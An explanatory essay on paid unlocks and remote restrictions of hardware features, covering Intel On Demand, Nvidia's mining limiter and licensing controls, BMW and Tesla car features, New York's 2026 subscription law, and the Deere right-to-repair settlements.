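Chipmakers have long sold the same chip in several versions with parts permanently disabled, because one design is cheaper to make than several. Intel's 486SX of 1991 was a 486DX with its maths unit turned off, and it cost less. Buyers of such chips generally accept this, and some could not have afforded the full version. A chip that can be unlocked later is at least as useful as one that cannot, but its buyer can see that the disabled part works and that only a payment is needed to turn it on.

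The reply also holds only if the locked chip was cheaper than it would otherwise have been. HPCwire could not get Intel to explain what unlocking would cost, so buyers at launch could not tell whether they were getting a discount or facing an added fee.

AMD, Intel's main rival in server processors, did not charge separately for features on its chips, which made this harder for Intel. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis doubted that making users pay for silicon was a winning strategy, though he thought the accelerators could become important as software caught up. Jim McGregor of Tirias Research liked the idea in theory. He expected it to suit cloud companies, which already charge by the minute, better than businesses with their own servers. He thought those businesses would find it awkward to go back and order an accelerator, and would need several years to get used to it.

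### How On Demand ended

Intel made the On Demand project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub read-only on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Intel also removed most On Demand pages from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* noted that the feature is missing from Xeon 6, the generation that Intel began selling in 2024. This suggests Intel had decided against extending On Demand well before it archived the page.

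Intel gave little public explanation, and the reported reasons come from the trade press. TechRadar wrote that customers had rejected paying for inactive parts of a chip. HotHardware thought unpopularity was the likely reason. Tom's Hardware was more cautious in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. It treated the disappearance of the software support and documents as a strong sign that Intel had abandoned the scheme, and doubted that the scheme had ever taken off.

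Low demand is a plausible explanation, but none of these reports gave sales figures. Customers may have disliked paying to unlock features, or may have had no software that used the accelerators. Intel was also losing server customers to AMD during these years and may not have wanted to give them another reason to leave. Each of these would result in few sales, but only customers' dislike of paying to unlock features is about the lock itself.

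IBM's customers had fewer alternative suppliers than Intel's. They could also turn capacity up for a busy month and down again afterwards, whereas Intel's customers could only buy a one-time licence later for a part that was already in the machine.

### Nvidia's limits on graphics cards

Nvidia has restricted its graphics cards by type of use instead of selling an unlock. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then earned by doing huge numbers of calculations. Nvidia announced in February that its forthcoming GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, leaving games unaffected. In May it extended the limiter to newly made versions of several other cards, which were labelled "Lite Hash Rate" after the usual measure of mining speed.

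Nvidia told buyers about the mining limiter before they paid, and it did not limit cards it had already sold. It said the limiter was meant to help gamers, but Nvidia also stood to gain, because it launched a separate line of processors for miners at the same time. These had no display outputs, so miners could not later resell them cheaply to gamers in competition with new cards.

Miners defeated Nvidia's limiter. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which removed most of the reason for the limiter, and Nvidia left it out of its next generation of cards.

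An older restriction relies on a licence, with no technical lock. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, to forbid using the driver in data centres. GeForce cards are made for gamers, and a top one then cost about $700, while the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre processor, cost several thousand. Nvidia said it had not designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded server racks, and that it did not mean to stop researchers using them on a small scale. Many customers suspected that it mainly wanted to protect its more expensive products. The clause made an exception for blockchain processing, the same kind of work that Nvidia slowed down three years later.

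The exhaustion doctrine does little to help the card's owner, because the restriction is in the licence for the driver, and the card is of little use without a driver. Someone who bought a card before the change would also encounter the new terms when downloading a newer driver. The card works normally in a data centre, so the clause matters most to hosting companies, which advertise the hardware they run and need to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

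Nvidia uses a technical control on virtual GPUs. Its software lets a company split one graphics processor between several virtual machines, which are separate simulated computers on the same server. The company buys the cards and then pays for software licences. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server for a limited period and renews it regularly. If it cannot get one, it works normally for the first 20 minutes after starting. The software then limits it to 15 frames per second, which is too slow for comfortable use, and then to 3 after 24 hours. It also restricts programs that use the graphics processor for calculation. The limits disappear once the machine gets a licence.

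Nvidia has publicly rejected the idea of kill switches in its AI chips, and its licensing control acts on the software, not the chip. But if a company stops paying for the licences, its staff's virtual desktops can become barely usable, even though it owns the hardware. Performance declines gradually, so administrators have a day to repair a broken licence server before the worst limits apply. Customers can also avoid the licences by giving a whole card to one machine and running it with Nvidia's ordinary driver, an option that a car owner with a starter interrupt does not have.

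## Car features sold by subscription or removed after sale

In 2022, BMW's heated seats became the best-known case of a maker charging for a part already in the product, and TechInsights compared Intel On Demand to them. BMW ended the heated-seat subscription in 2023, but drivers still pay carmakers for other features that software turns on. Carmakers can also remove features remotely. Tesla removed features from a used car, and its battery updates reduced range or slowed charging in many older cars.

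### BMW's heated seats

In July 2022 BMW began selling heated front seats through its online shop to British owners who had not ordered them with the car, though the heaters were already installed. Top Gear's *BMW launches heated seat and steering wheel subscription service in the UK* (2022) listed monthly prices of £15 for the seats, £10 for a heated steering wheel, £10 for automatic high beams and £35 for active cruise control. Owners could also pay £150 for a year of heated seats, £250 for three years or £350 for permanent use, according to Car Throttle's *BMW Now Charges £15 Per Month For Heated Seats Already Installed*. BMW made similar offers in other countries, including South Korea, but not in the United States.

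At £15 a month, the monthly plan costs more than the £350 permanent option from the 24th month. An owner who pays for only four winter months a year passes £350 in the sixth winter. One who pays all year round for three years spends £540, more than twice the price of the three-year plan. CarAdvice's *BMW heated seat subscription service ending overseas, Australian plans unclear* gives Australian prices of A$29 a month or A$589 for the life of the car, so the monthly plan there became more expensive in the 21st month. Monthly payment made sense for a trial or a cold spell, and for few other uses.

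BMW's explanations were hard to reconcile. Fortune (2022) reported the company as saying that most drivers had not bought these options and that it did not want to charge people for things they didn't use. But The Drive reported that 90 per cent of BMWs are sold with seat heating, and that BMW aimed to save money in the factory by fitting heaters to every car. Both could be true if the first statement concerned one country or other items in the shop. If the 90 per cent figure is right, though, only about one new car in ten had a heater left to unlock.

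Many people were furious anyway. Some seem to have thought, wrongly, that BMW was charging owners who had already paid for heated seats. In 2018, the company had also tried to charge $80 a year for Apple CarPlay, which shows an iPhone's apps on the car's screen, but it backed down after buyers complained.

In September 2023 Pieter Nota, BMW's board member for sales and marketing, told Autocar that the company had stopped selling heated seats by subscription because too few customers accepted it. Nota said people felt they were paying twice, though he said they were not. As with Intel On Demand, buyers could not tell whether the locked version had cost them less. BMW went back to selling heated seats and steering wheels as factory options (TechCentral, *BMW backs down over subscriptions for heated seats*, 2023). It kept its subscriptions for software and services, including driving and parking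 assistance (Alaniz, *BMW Heated Seat Subscription Is Dead Due To Low Acceptance Rate*, 2023).

BMW's withdrawal of the heated-seat unlock is limited evidence that the public rejected it, because only a tenth of buyers could use it and take-up would have been low even without objections. Still, BMW could, at little extra cost, have kept the heaters in every car and the £350 unlock on sale, but it chose to remove both.

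### A used Tesla that lost its Autopilot

Owners of BMWs without heated seats had lost nothing they once had. Alec, a Tesla buyer whose surname the press withheld, did. Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* told the story in February 2020, and Electrek's *Tesla takes away Autopilot from used Model S sold through dealer* (2020) set out the dates:

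- On 15 November 2019 Tesla sold a 2017 Model S at auction to a dealer, with Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, its two driver-assistance packages.
- On 18 November Tesla checked the car remotely and decided that it should not have either package.
- On 20 December Alec bought the car from the dealer, who advertised both.
- In January 2020 a software update removed them.

The two packages were worth $8,000. Tesla told Alec that his car was one of those it had found set up for Autopilot versions their owners had not paid for. In Tesla's view, removing the packages corrected a record. But Tesla had sold this car itself, and checked it three days after the sale. A dealer who found that a car had been sold with better wheels than the invoice listed would have to ask the buyer to return them, while Tesla only had to send an update.

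Alec's contract was with the dealer, and exhaustion did not oblige Tesla to leave the software in place. No court had to decide the matter, because Tesla restored the features within about a week of the report. Tangermann's *Tesla Returns Autopilot Features to Used Car After Outrage* reports that Tesla called the removal unintentional and a "miscommunication". The Next Web's *Tesla finally returns Autopilot to second-hand Model S owner* (2020) argues that the problem is wider, because anyone buying a used Tesla from an independent dealer cannot tell whether Tesla agrees with the advertisement.

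In a similar case in 2022, Tesla used software to limit a Model S battery to the car's original capacity, which cut its range by about 80 miles, and asked the third owner for $4,500 to lift the limit. The car was originally a Model S 60, but Tesla had replaced its failing battery with a larger one under warranty years earlier, and it had since been sold twice as a Model S 90. Tesla backed down after Jason Hughes, an independent Tesla specialist, described the case on Twitter. Tesla had a better argument this time, since nobody had ever paid it for the larger battery, but it still lost the public argument because the third owner had paid for a car with that range.

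### Updates that cut range and charging speed

In the spring of 2019, after parked Teslas caught fire in Shanghai and Hong Kong, Tesla sent out what it called a precautionary update that changed how the Model S and Model X charged and cooled their batteries. Some owners of older cars then found that their range had dropped or that fast charging took longer. They had not agreed to this trade-off and could not go back to the earlier software.

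David Rasmussen, a Model S owner in California, sued Tesla in August 2019 on behalf of owners whose cars had lost battery voltage after an update. According to the owners' lawyers, the update cut maximum voltage by about 10 per cent for three months and by about 7 per cent for another seven, until Tesla issued a correction in March 2020. Tesla settled in 2021 for $1.5 million. The 1,743 owners received $625 each, about $1.09 million in all, and most of the rest went to lawyers' fees. The owners' lawyers said $625 was many times the value of what each owner had temporarily lost. By the time of the settlement, Tesla had restored full voltage on 1,552 of the cars and replaced the battery in 57.

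In 2021 Oslo's conciliation council, a lay body that hears civil disputes before they reach a court, ordered Tesla to pay 136,000 kroner (then about $16,000) to each of 30 Norwegian owners who had complained of reduced charging speed and capacity. That was about 25 times what the Americans received. Tesla had not filed a response, so the council never heard a defence, and the company could still take the dispute to the district court. The award is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would have valued slower charging.

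In 2019, a lawyer for some owners asked the US road safety regulator to investigate, arguing that Tesla had used the software update to hide a defect and avoid recalling dangerous batteries. The regulator refused in 2021, pointing to the lack of recent fires of the kind the petition described. That decision did not refute Tesla's stated reason for the update, and if the update did prevent fires, it benefited both owners and other road users. Tesla could have told owners in advance how much range they would lose and offered money or a new battery to those who lost most, but owners had to sue to get the $625.

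In 2023 other Tesla owners filed a class action in California, alleging that automatic updates had cut the range of their Model S and Model X cars and that some had paid outsiders to undo the change. They relied partly on the federal computer-crime law that software customers had tried to use against their suppliers thirty years earlier.

### What drivers say and what they buy

Survey results on drivers' willingness to pay vary widely with the question. Fortune cited an April 2022 study by Cox Automotive, a car-sales services company, in which three-quarters of consumers said they would not pay a monthly or annual fee for most items on a new car. In the same study, 92 per cent wanted heated and cooled seats included in the purchase price, and 89 per cent wanted the same for remote start.

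S&P Global Mobility's *What Connected Car Services are Consumers Willing to Pay For* (2023) took the opposite line, that the outrage over BMW and General Motors did not match reality and that drivers who had tried connected services were largely satisfied. Its figures for the following years start high and then drop:

| Survey | People asked | Main finding on payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P Global Mobility, 2024 | Nearly 8,000 worldwide | 86% would pay for connected services |
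| S&P Global Mobility, 2025 | Over 9,000 worldwide | 68% would pay |
| Cubic³, 2025 | 8,000 in the US, UK, Germany and Japan | Americans would pay most, $8.52 a month |
| Smartcar, 2025 | 1,000 in the US and Europe | 76% believed they had no subscription |

The first row's sample comes from S&P Global Mobility's *2024 Connected Car Consumer Survey* (2024), in which most respondents also said they would pay for functional updates through an annual subscription. The fall to 68 per cent, reported by S&P Global Mobility (2025), is far too large to be sampling error with groups this size, though a change in the mix of countries or cars could account for part of it. Even 68 per cent overstates demand, because only a third of respondents to S&P Global Mobility's *2025 Connected Car Consumer Survey* (2025) wanted to subscribe, and the others preferred a free trial or nothing.

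S&P merged four surveys into one for 2026 and dropped most questions that were not about particular features, so the series cannot show whether the decline continued (S&P Global, *2026 Connected Car Consumer Sentiment Study*, 2026). Deloitte's *2026 Global Automotive Consumer Study* (2026), which surveyed more than 28,500 consumers in 27 markets, found that they were most willing to pay for emergency assistance, pedestrian detection and anti-theft tracking. Cox's respondents had overwhelmingly wanted safety features included in the price. These findings are compatible because people can value a feature highly and still expect it to come with the car.

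The two smaller companies in the table have a commercial interest in the results. Cubic³ supplies carmakers with connectivity, and Automotive World relayed its conclusion that willingness to pay would probably rise, but Cubic³'s figure of $8.52 is less than half what BMW charged for heated seats. Smartcar links apps to cars. Its result is hard to interpret because around 40 per cent of its respondents did not know that their car had connected services, according to Highways News' *Survey reveals ‘overwhelming amount of drivers’ not using car subscription services*.

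Sales figures are better evidence than intentions, and driver assistance stands out in them. Tesla had about 1.1 million customers for Full Self-Driving at the end of 2025, roughly one for every eight cars it had ever delivered, and nearly 70 per cent of them had paid for it outright. At about the same time, General Motors had more than 600,000 customers for Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, and had told investors to expect more than $200 million of revenue from it in 2025. Many of those customers had not yet had to decide whether to pay for it, because GM includes the first three years in the price of the car. GM also seems to be making slow progress towards its 2021 goal of up to $25 billion a year from subscriptions of all kinds by 2030, a figure repeated in *NYS law restricts subscription fees for built-in car features* (Hooke, 2026).

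### Objections to renting and objections to locked hardware

Most of the anger mixes two complaints, one about paying every month for something people used to buy once and the other about paying at all, monthly or once, for a part already in the car. BMW's offer helps to separate them because it had both a monthly and a one-time price. An owner who disliked only the monthly fees could have paid £350 once, much as if they had ordered the option at the factory. Few did, and according to Nota, people complained that they felt they had paid double, which is an objection to paying extra for hardware already in the car. S&P's 2025 study likewise found drivers frustrated when a car has the cameras or sensors but the maker charges for the feature.

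Installed hardware cannot fully explain which fees buyers reject, though. Full Self-Driving and Super Cruise also use cameras and computers that the owner has already bought, and people pay much more for them than BMW asked for its heated seats. Buyers also rejected a fee for CarPlay, which needed little beyond the car's existing screen and the owner's phone. A better explanation is whether the driver can see the seller doing continuing work. Driver assistance improves with updates and depends on maps and software that must be maintained. A heating element works the same way every winter, and carmakers had sold heated seats as a one-time option for decades.

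Paying over time draws less resistance when the permanent price is high, because the monthly plan then lets people try something expensive:

| Feature | Monthly price | Permanent price | Monthly becomes dearer in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW heated seats, UK, 2022 | £15 | £350 | Month 24 |
| Volkswagen ID.3 power upgrade, UK, 2025 | £16.50 | £649 | Month 40 |
| Ford BlueCruise hands-free driving, US | $49.99 | $2,495 | Month 50 |
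| Tesla Full Self-Driving, US, 2024 to early 2026 | $99 | $8,000 | Month 81 |

Nevertheless, 70 per cent of Tesla's Full Self-Driving customers paid outright. That figure overstates the preference for owning the feature, since some of them bought it before 2021, when there was no monthly plan, but many drivers would clearly rather own it. In February 2026, Tesla stopped selling it outright and offered only the subscription. Subscriptions attract carmakers because investors value monthly recurring revenue, according to InsideEVs' *Car Companies Know Subscription Fatigue Is Real*.

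Volkswagen's 2025 offer was a more direct case of charging buyers to unlock what their car could already do. Some versions of the ID.3, an electric hatchback, came with 201 horsepower, and owners could pay to raise that to 228 without any change to the motor. Volkswagen argued that buyers could get a sportier car later without paying a higher price at the start. The permanent upgrade stayed with the car, so a second owner would keep it, a rule that would have helped Alec. The reaction was hostile anyway. *Highway Robbery*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, quotes a reporter's sarcastic remark that motoring journalists still seemed to prefer owning a whole thing to renting a bit of it. The remark was about the monthly fee of about $22, which most coverage led with, although owners could also buy the permanent upgrade for £649.

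The evidence suggests that buyers object more to the lock than to the payment plan, at least for simple hardware. It would be stronger if a carmaker had sold the same locked part only for a single payment, with no monthly price to attract headlines. Intel did roughly that with its $50 processor unlock code, which also angered people, but car buyers may react differently from computer buyers.

### New York's law and bills in other states

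On 23 November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bars manufacturers, dealers and their agents from offering subscriptions for some built-in car features. It covers features that use hardware already in the car at purchase or lease and would work after activation without continuing cost or support from the seller or a third party. Buyers made much the same distinction when they rejected heated-seat fees but paid for driver assistance. *New York bars subscription fees for some built-in car features* (2026) calculates that the law takes effect on 21 February 2027, 90 days after signing, while the governor's office gave 27 February.

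New York's legislature had to pass the bill twice. An earlier version passed both houses in June 2025, but Governor Hochul vetoed it on 5 December (Plural Policy, *S 5708*, 2025). The 2026 bill passed the Senate by 57 votes to 3.

The exemptions are broad, covering navigation updates, infotainment, satellite radio, roadside assistance, driver assistance that depends on software, and services that need a mobile network. The governor's announcement listed hands-free driving as a target, but Padeanu points out in *New York Bans Car Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has* that the text appears not to cover it. Roland Rust, a University of Maryland marketing scholar, told Hooke that most car subscriptions are software-based, so many might escape the ban. A carmaker could also be tempted to route a seat heater through a phone app and call it a connected service, though it would have to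 show that the heater needs the network to keep working.

New York's ban on subscriptions for car features also does not cover one-off charges. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill as first printed, defines a subscription as a service in exchange for a recurring payment, and the amended *Senate Bill S9348A* (New York State Senate, 2026) keeps that definition. An earlier version, *Assembly Bill A9062B* (New York State Senate, 2023–24 session), would also have banned any "post-purchase fee" for such features. Under the law as signed, BMW could not have offered heated seats in New York for a monthly fee but could have sold the permanent unlock. If buyers mainly dislike the lock, the law bans the less important part of the offer.

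The law might not cover Volkswagen's extra horsepower if the company sold the ID.3 in America. The bill's first printing covers a "convenience or safety function" that sellers typically offer as an upgrade, and faster acceleration arguably serves neither purpose. The law also doesn't address removing a feature, so it would not have helped Alec, and it excludes loan and lease payments, which leaves starter-interrupt devices to other rules. The penalty is at most $250 per point of sale for each violation, about what BMW would have collected from one driver in 14 months at $18 a month. How much that deters a carmaker depends on how the state counts violations, and the Department of State may write rules on enforcement.

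Other states have made less progress. New Hampshire's 2026 bill died in the legislature, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1146 (2026)* (2026). In New Jersey, a May 2023 amendment extended an earlier bill to one-off fees, according to LegiScan's *NJ A4519* (2023), but the bill did not become law. Legislators tried again in January 2026 with a bill on required subscriptions, described in LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S568* (2026). *Highway Robbery* describes a similar Massachusetts proposal that would ban subscriptions for installed hardware, with nearly the same wording as New York's.

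## Tractor repair locks and the Deere settlements

Repair locks can do more harm than locks on features such as heated seats, because they can keep the whole machine from working. A farmer whose combine stops during harvest may lose part of the crop. On many recent machines, replacing the broken part is not enough to get the machine going again. Someone must also authorize the repair with software that, until recently, the maker supplied in full only to its dealers. Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors and is the largest manufacturer of farm machinery in the United States, has drawn most of the complaints about these locks. In 2026 it agreed to settle two lawsuits over them, one by farmers and one by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states.

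### How the lock works

Modern farm machines rely on electronic control units, or controllers, which are small computers that each run one part of the machine. A large tractor or combine can have more than 20, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025). A repair that involves one of them goes roughly like this:

1. A controller detects a fault, stores a code and shows it on the screen in the cab. Depending on the fault, the machine carries on, slows down or stops.
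2. A technician connects a laptop running Deere's repair software, usually by cable, to read the code and test the suspected part.
3. The technician replaces the part. If it is a controller, or one of certain sensors and valves that work with a controller, the machine does not accept it yet.
4. The software downloads a file for the machine from Deere's server and installs it on the controller, which pairs the new part with the machine.
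5. The software calibrates the part and clears the code.

On an older tractor, the job ended at step 3, and many farmers did it themselves. On a newer one, a farmer could fit the part but still need a dealer for step 4, and sometimes for the tests and calibration.

Emissions faults can cause a longer stoppage. Most new diesel engines clean their exhaust by spraying a urea-based fluid into it. If the engine's software detects a fault in that system, it cuts power in stages until the machine can barely move, a state farmers call limp mode. Manufacturers added this slowdown to satisfy federal pollution rules. Even after fixing the fault, the owner may need the repair software to restore full power.

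Deere controls who can repair its machines by choosing who gets the software. This doesn't require anyone at Deere to send a command, unlike the remote shutdown of Deere machines looted in Ukraine in 2022.

### The dealers' tool and the farmers' tool

Deere has made two versions of the software, which it calls Service ADVISOR. Dealers license the full version. In August 2017 Deere began offering a weaker version, Customer Service ADVISOR, to farmers and independent mechanics through its dealers, and in May 2022 it started selling that version on its website.

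| | Dealer version | Farmer version in early 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault codes | Full diagnostic information | More limited information |
| Installing Deere's software on a controller | Yes | No |
| Tests and calibrations | All | Some missing |
| Deere's database of known fixes | Yes | No |
| Helpdesk staffed by Deere engineers | Yes | No |
| Who could get it | Authorised dealers only | Anyone, for $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal |

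At those prices, a farmer who kept the weaker tool for ten years would pay $26,200 and still have to call a dealer to replace a controller. Repair software from companies such as Bosch works with Deere machines but cannot reprogram the controllers either.

Dealers charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024 and generally billed for travel time. If a technician drives an hour each way and spends half an hour loading a file, the bill at $180 an hour is $450 before mileage, even if the farmer has already fitted the part. Waiting can cost more than the bill. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who became a lead plaintiff against Deere, said a dealer kept his fertiliser spreader in the shop for 28 days in 2019, according to an NBC News report quoted in Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*.

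### Repair rights before the lawsuits

American farmers gained the right to bypass these locks years before most could use it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work, such as a tractor's firmware, but the Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions. Deere opposed an exemption for vehicles in 2015, arguing that a buyer receives only an implied licence to operate the software in the machine. The Librarian granted it anyway, allowing owners of cars, trucks and tractors to bypass a lock to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify the vehicle. In 2018 the Librarian extended the exemption to mechanics working for the owner, and the 2024 renewal runs until October 2027.

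The exemption protects farmers from a copyright claim but, like the exhaustion rule, does not require Deere to give them any software. The Act still bans selling tools made for breaking the locks, so an owner needs either the skill to break them or a pirated copy of the dealer's software, which some farmers bought through online forums. If the Texas judge's reasoning in the NEON case is right, the exemption also does not override a contract that forbids tampering with the code.

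Farmers also asked state legislatures for help. There was a precedent in cars, where a 2012 Massachusetts law had led carmakers to agree nationally to give independent garages the diagnostic tools that dealers use. The farm equipment makers' trade association voluntarily pledged in 2018 to supply the tools owners need to maintain and repair their machines. Deere signed a similar agreement in 2023 with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farmers' organisation. The FTC alleged that Deere cited these promises to resist state bills while keeping its full repair tool for its dealers.

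Colorado passed the first state repair law for farm equipment in 2023. It requires makers to give owners and independent mechanics the software and tools they need. The FTC alleged that Deere changed nothing in response and offered the same weaker tool there as in other states. California, Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington also had repair laws in force by January 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026). These laws mostly cover consumer electronics such as phones, so they did little for farmers.

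### The antitrust case

The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined a month later. Their case concerned two aftermarkets, which are markets for repairs, parts or supplies for a product the customer already owns. One was for fully functional repair tools, which only Deere supplied. The other was for "restricted repairs", which require such a tool, so only Deere's dealers could do them.

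Deere does not carry out repairs itself, but the FTC argued that it benefits from steering them to dealers because this tends to sell more Deere parts. Dealers fit Deere's own parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent mechanics more often buy cheaper generic ones.

The FTC argued that the lock also led farmers to take repairs to dealers when they did not need to. A fault code usually does not tell the farmer whether the repair will need the dealer's tool, so some farmers go straight to the dealer rather than risk starting a job they cannot finish. A Deere witness said the company kept no guide to which codes an owner could resolve without a dealer. Compiling one would take sixteen hours of engineers' time for each model, among other work.

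Deere asked the court to reject the case on the written claims alone. Judge Iain Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* issued on 9 June 2025. A judge ruling on such a request must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he decided only that the case could continue.

Deere argued that it could not monopolise a repair market in which it did not compete. Judge Johnston answered that what mattered was whether Deere could control prices or exclude competitors, and that it allegedly did both by deciding who received the tool. Deere also wanted the FTC to fit its claim into an established type of antitrust violation, such as tying one product to another. Johnston did not require this and looked instead at the effect on competition, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

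### Buyers who knew about the restriction

Deere's best argument was that farmers had known about its repair policy when they bought their machines, and the complaint itself began with the words "For decades". By this reasoning, buyers who knew the terms and still chose a Deere had accepted the cost of repairs as part of the price.

The leading case on this point, *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), is about photocopiers. Kodak sold and serviced copying equipment, and when independent firms began servicing it too, Kodak made it harder for them to get parts. Eighteen of them sued in 1987. Kodak argued that it faced strong competition in copiers, so it could not overcharge for service without losing buyers to other brands. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that this argument did not automatically defeat the claim. Competition between brands protects buyers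 only if they can estimate the lifetime cost of each machine, and it does little for owners who would find it expensive to switch.

Suppose one tractor costs $300,000 and needs $6,000 of repairs a year, while a rival costs $310,000 and needs $3,000. Over 15 years, the first costs $390,000 in total and the second $355,000. If buyers knew this, they would choose the rival, and the first maker would have to lower its prices. Buyers who can compare only the purchase prices choose the first tractor. After that, paying for repairs is cheaper than replacing the tractor, so the maker can keep charging $6,000 a year.

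The three dissenting justices expected the ruling to cause a flood of lawsuits, according to *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (2012). Commentators disagreed about what the decision implied, but Patterson, in *Product Definition, Product Information, and Market Power*, reports that they all seemed to see its emphasis on the cost of information as a departure from earlier economic analysis. Many lower courts later applied the decision only where a seller had tightened its repair policy after customers bought. Johnston read it more broadly, treating a policy change and a buyer's inability to work out lifetime costs as separate ways to meet the test.

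He also doubted that the FTC needed to rely on *Kodak*. That case concerned whether a firm without power over the original product could still have power over repairs, whereas the FTC alleged that Deere also dominated the market for large tractors and combines. Knowing the repair costs helps a farmer less when there are few other brands to choose from.

The judge wrote that a farmer could know about the restriction without appreciating its effect. Farmers might not know how often a repair would need the dealer's tool, how far away the nearest dealer would be, or how much extra they would pay for parts. A line in the sales contract about dealer-only software would not be enough to tell them this. IBM's mainframe customers could look up the price and expiry date of each upgrade before they signed, but even Deere could not easily tell a farmer which faults would need a dealer.

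Outside court, Deere had also argued that wider access could let people disable pollution controls, make machines unsafe or expose its software. Someone able to rewrite engine firmware could do the first two, but the dealers' tool only installs files that Deere supplies, and the technician cannot read or alter the code in them. The FTC added that makers of cars and diesel trucks already gave owners and independent mechanics what they needed, as Deere itself did in other countries. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency weakened the pollution argument further by issuing guidance that the Clean Air Act does not stop owners from temporarily overriding emissions controls to make a repair. The case settled before any court weighed Deere's safety arguments.

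### The class settlement

Farmers had themselves sued Deere in 2022. *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (Neeley, 2026) reports that at least 17 farms in several states filed cases. The courts combined the cases before Judge Johnston. The farmers accused Deere of conspiring with its dealers as well as monopolising repairs. On 6 April 2026 Deere (2026) announced a settlement "with no finding of wrongdoing".

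Deere will pay $99 million into a fund for people who paid the company or its dealers to repair large farm equipment between 10 January 2018 and 18 May 2026. For ten years, it must also supply the digital tools needed for maintenance, diagnosis and repair. The settlement covers medium and large tractors, combines, cotton and sugarcane harvesters, sprayers and several kinds of planting and tillage equipment, according to *$99M John Deere Settlement to End Antitrust Litigation*.

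The settlement fund equals 26 to 53 per cent of what farmers were estimated to have overpaid, compared with the usual 5 to 15 per cent. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes these figures from an article in The Drive, which was based on a court filing. At those percentages, total overcharges would be between about $187 million and $381 million. US antitrust law triples the damages of a plaintiff who wins at trial, so the fund is about 9 to 18 per cent of what a complete victory could have brought. But the farmers could also have lost and received nothing.

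The class has more than 200,000 members, so the average payment is small. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* put it at roughly $395 after legal fees. Willie Cade, who has long campaigned for farmers' repair rights, told the site that this was less than the cost of one dealer service call for a typical 500-acre farm. He also complained that the claims process relied on labour records that only Deere holds, and that the promise of tools on "fair and reasonable terms" set no maximum price.

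Jared Wilson, whose farm was one of the named plaintiffs, turned against the deal, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and asking the court to reject it (Neeley, 2026, *Farmer Fights Deere's $99M Settlement*). The farm's main objection, quoted by 404 Media, was that class members would lose the ability to challenge Deere's repair monopoly together "for a generation". That is a large concession for farmers who expect to keep buying Deere machines, and $395 looks like poor compensation unless the new tools work.

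Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval on 18 May, as DTN's *Deere Planned Settlement Clears Hurdle* (2026) reported, and issued an amended approval on 17 August, after the farmers and Deere had agreed to add a sentence saying that their settlement covered the same tools as the FTC's. The judge turned down Wilson's request to file further arguments about the change and wrote that the farm had offered no evidence for its hints of misconduct by the class's lawyers. Wilson's objection still stands. According to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026), objections were due by 4 December 2026 and claims by 31 December, with a hearing on final approval on 19 January 2027.

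### The FTC order

In January 2025, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against suing Deere because, he said, the lawsuit disrupted settlement talks. Under his leadership the agency kept litigating, and on 8 July 2026 it filed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) with Deere's agreement. Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

For ten years, Deere must offer every owner and independent mechanic in the country repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. The order lists 27 functions, including clearing fault codes, installing software on new controllers, resetting electronic locks that prevent a repair, and restoring an engine after an emissions shutdown. Deere had to provide most of them immediately but has until 31 December 2026 to add some others, such as reprogramming a machine offline, which matters in fields with no mobile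 signal. Some functions for engines from one unnamed supplier require that company's approval, which Deere must try to obtain.

The order is more specific about price than Cade thought the farmers' settlement was. It lists seven factors for deciding whether terms are fair and reasonable, including what dealers pay after discounts, what other makers charge and what farmers can afford. Deere must explain to the FTC how it set its price, but the order does not guarantee farmers the price dealers pay.

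Deere must release a new repair tool to everyone once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026) explained in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that a tool that widespread has passed the trial stage and is likely to affect competition. Deere could still keep a tool exclusive by limiting it to, say, 40 per cent of locations, but it would have to accept slower repairs at the rest.

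Deere must also tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. If Deere breaks the order, the FTC or a state can ask the court to hold it in contempt. They need to prove only that a violation more likely than not occurred, which is an easier standard than courts usually apply to contempt. Farmers receive no money under the order, and it does not affect their private claims, but the class settlement, if approved, will end many of those claims.

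404 Media judged the FTC's deal far better than the farmers' settlement, and the National Agricultural Law Center expects it to give farmers much more freedom over repairs. But it binds only Deere. Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026) reports that Rob Larew, president of the National Farmers Union, responded to the announcement by calling for a national law covering every brand. The order won't have the force of law until Johnston signs it, but Deere agreed to follow it in the meantime. The FTC lists the case as pending.

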